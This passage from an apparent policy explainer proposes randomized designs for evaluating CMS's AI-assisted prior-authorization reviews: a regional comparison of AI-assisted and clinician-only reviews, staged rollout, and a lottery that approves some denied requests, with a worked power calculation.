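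The comparison in the last row would show the effect of the AI. In half of the treated regions, vendors would use software to help with reviews, and in the other half clinicians would review every request without it. The deadlines and payment terms would be the same in both. CMS could test the payment terms in a similar way, by paying some vendors a fixed fee per review. Each extra comparison divides the regions into smaller groups, so CMS should probably test only one at first. The payment terms may be the better choice if CMS suspects that vendors deny care for profit, whatever software they use.

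CMS could also have started with 12 of the 60 regions, two for each vendor, and added the other 48 only after every vendor had met its deadlines for three months. Twelve regions are too few to reveal small changes in health. But CMS could have detected late decisions and broken portals without a comparison group, and these problems would have harmed far fewer patients.

A second lottery, among individual requests, could address Neprash's question directly. A computer would randomly approve one in ten of the requests that reviewers had decided to deny. These patients would get the treatment their doctor had recommended, as they usually would have before 2026, and CMS would record the reviewer's original decision without telling the doctor. Researchers would later compare these patients' health with that of patients whose denials stood. If the two groups did equally well, the denied treatments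 were probably of little use.

This would need no new regions and could be very precise. Suppose reviewers decide to deny 20,000 patients, so 2,000 get approval by lot, and half of each group answers a survey about pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the minimum detectable effect is about a quarter of a point:

2.8 × 2.5 × √(1/1,000 + 1/9,000) ≈ 0.23

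Resubmissions would weaken the comparison. If half of the denied patients later got the treatment, the measured difference could shrink by about half. CMS might also need new legal authority to pay for treatments that its reviewers had judged unnecessary. The lottery would exclude patients whose doctors never sent a request because of the paperwork, so it could supplement the comparison between regions but not replace it.

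CMS may still be able to use these designs, because it has said it could add regions and treatments in later years. A June 2025 planning document released by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A three-week wait could be fatal for some patients who need these services, so CMS should have the lottery, the baseline data and a rule for automatic approval in place before adding them.
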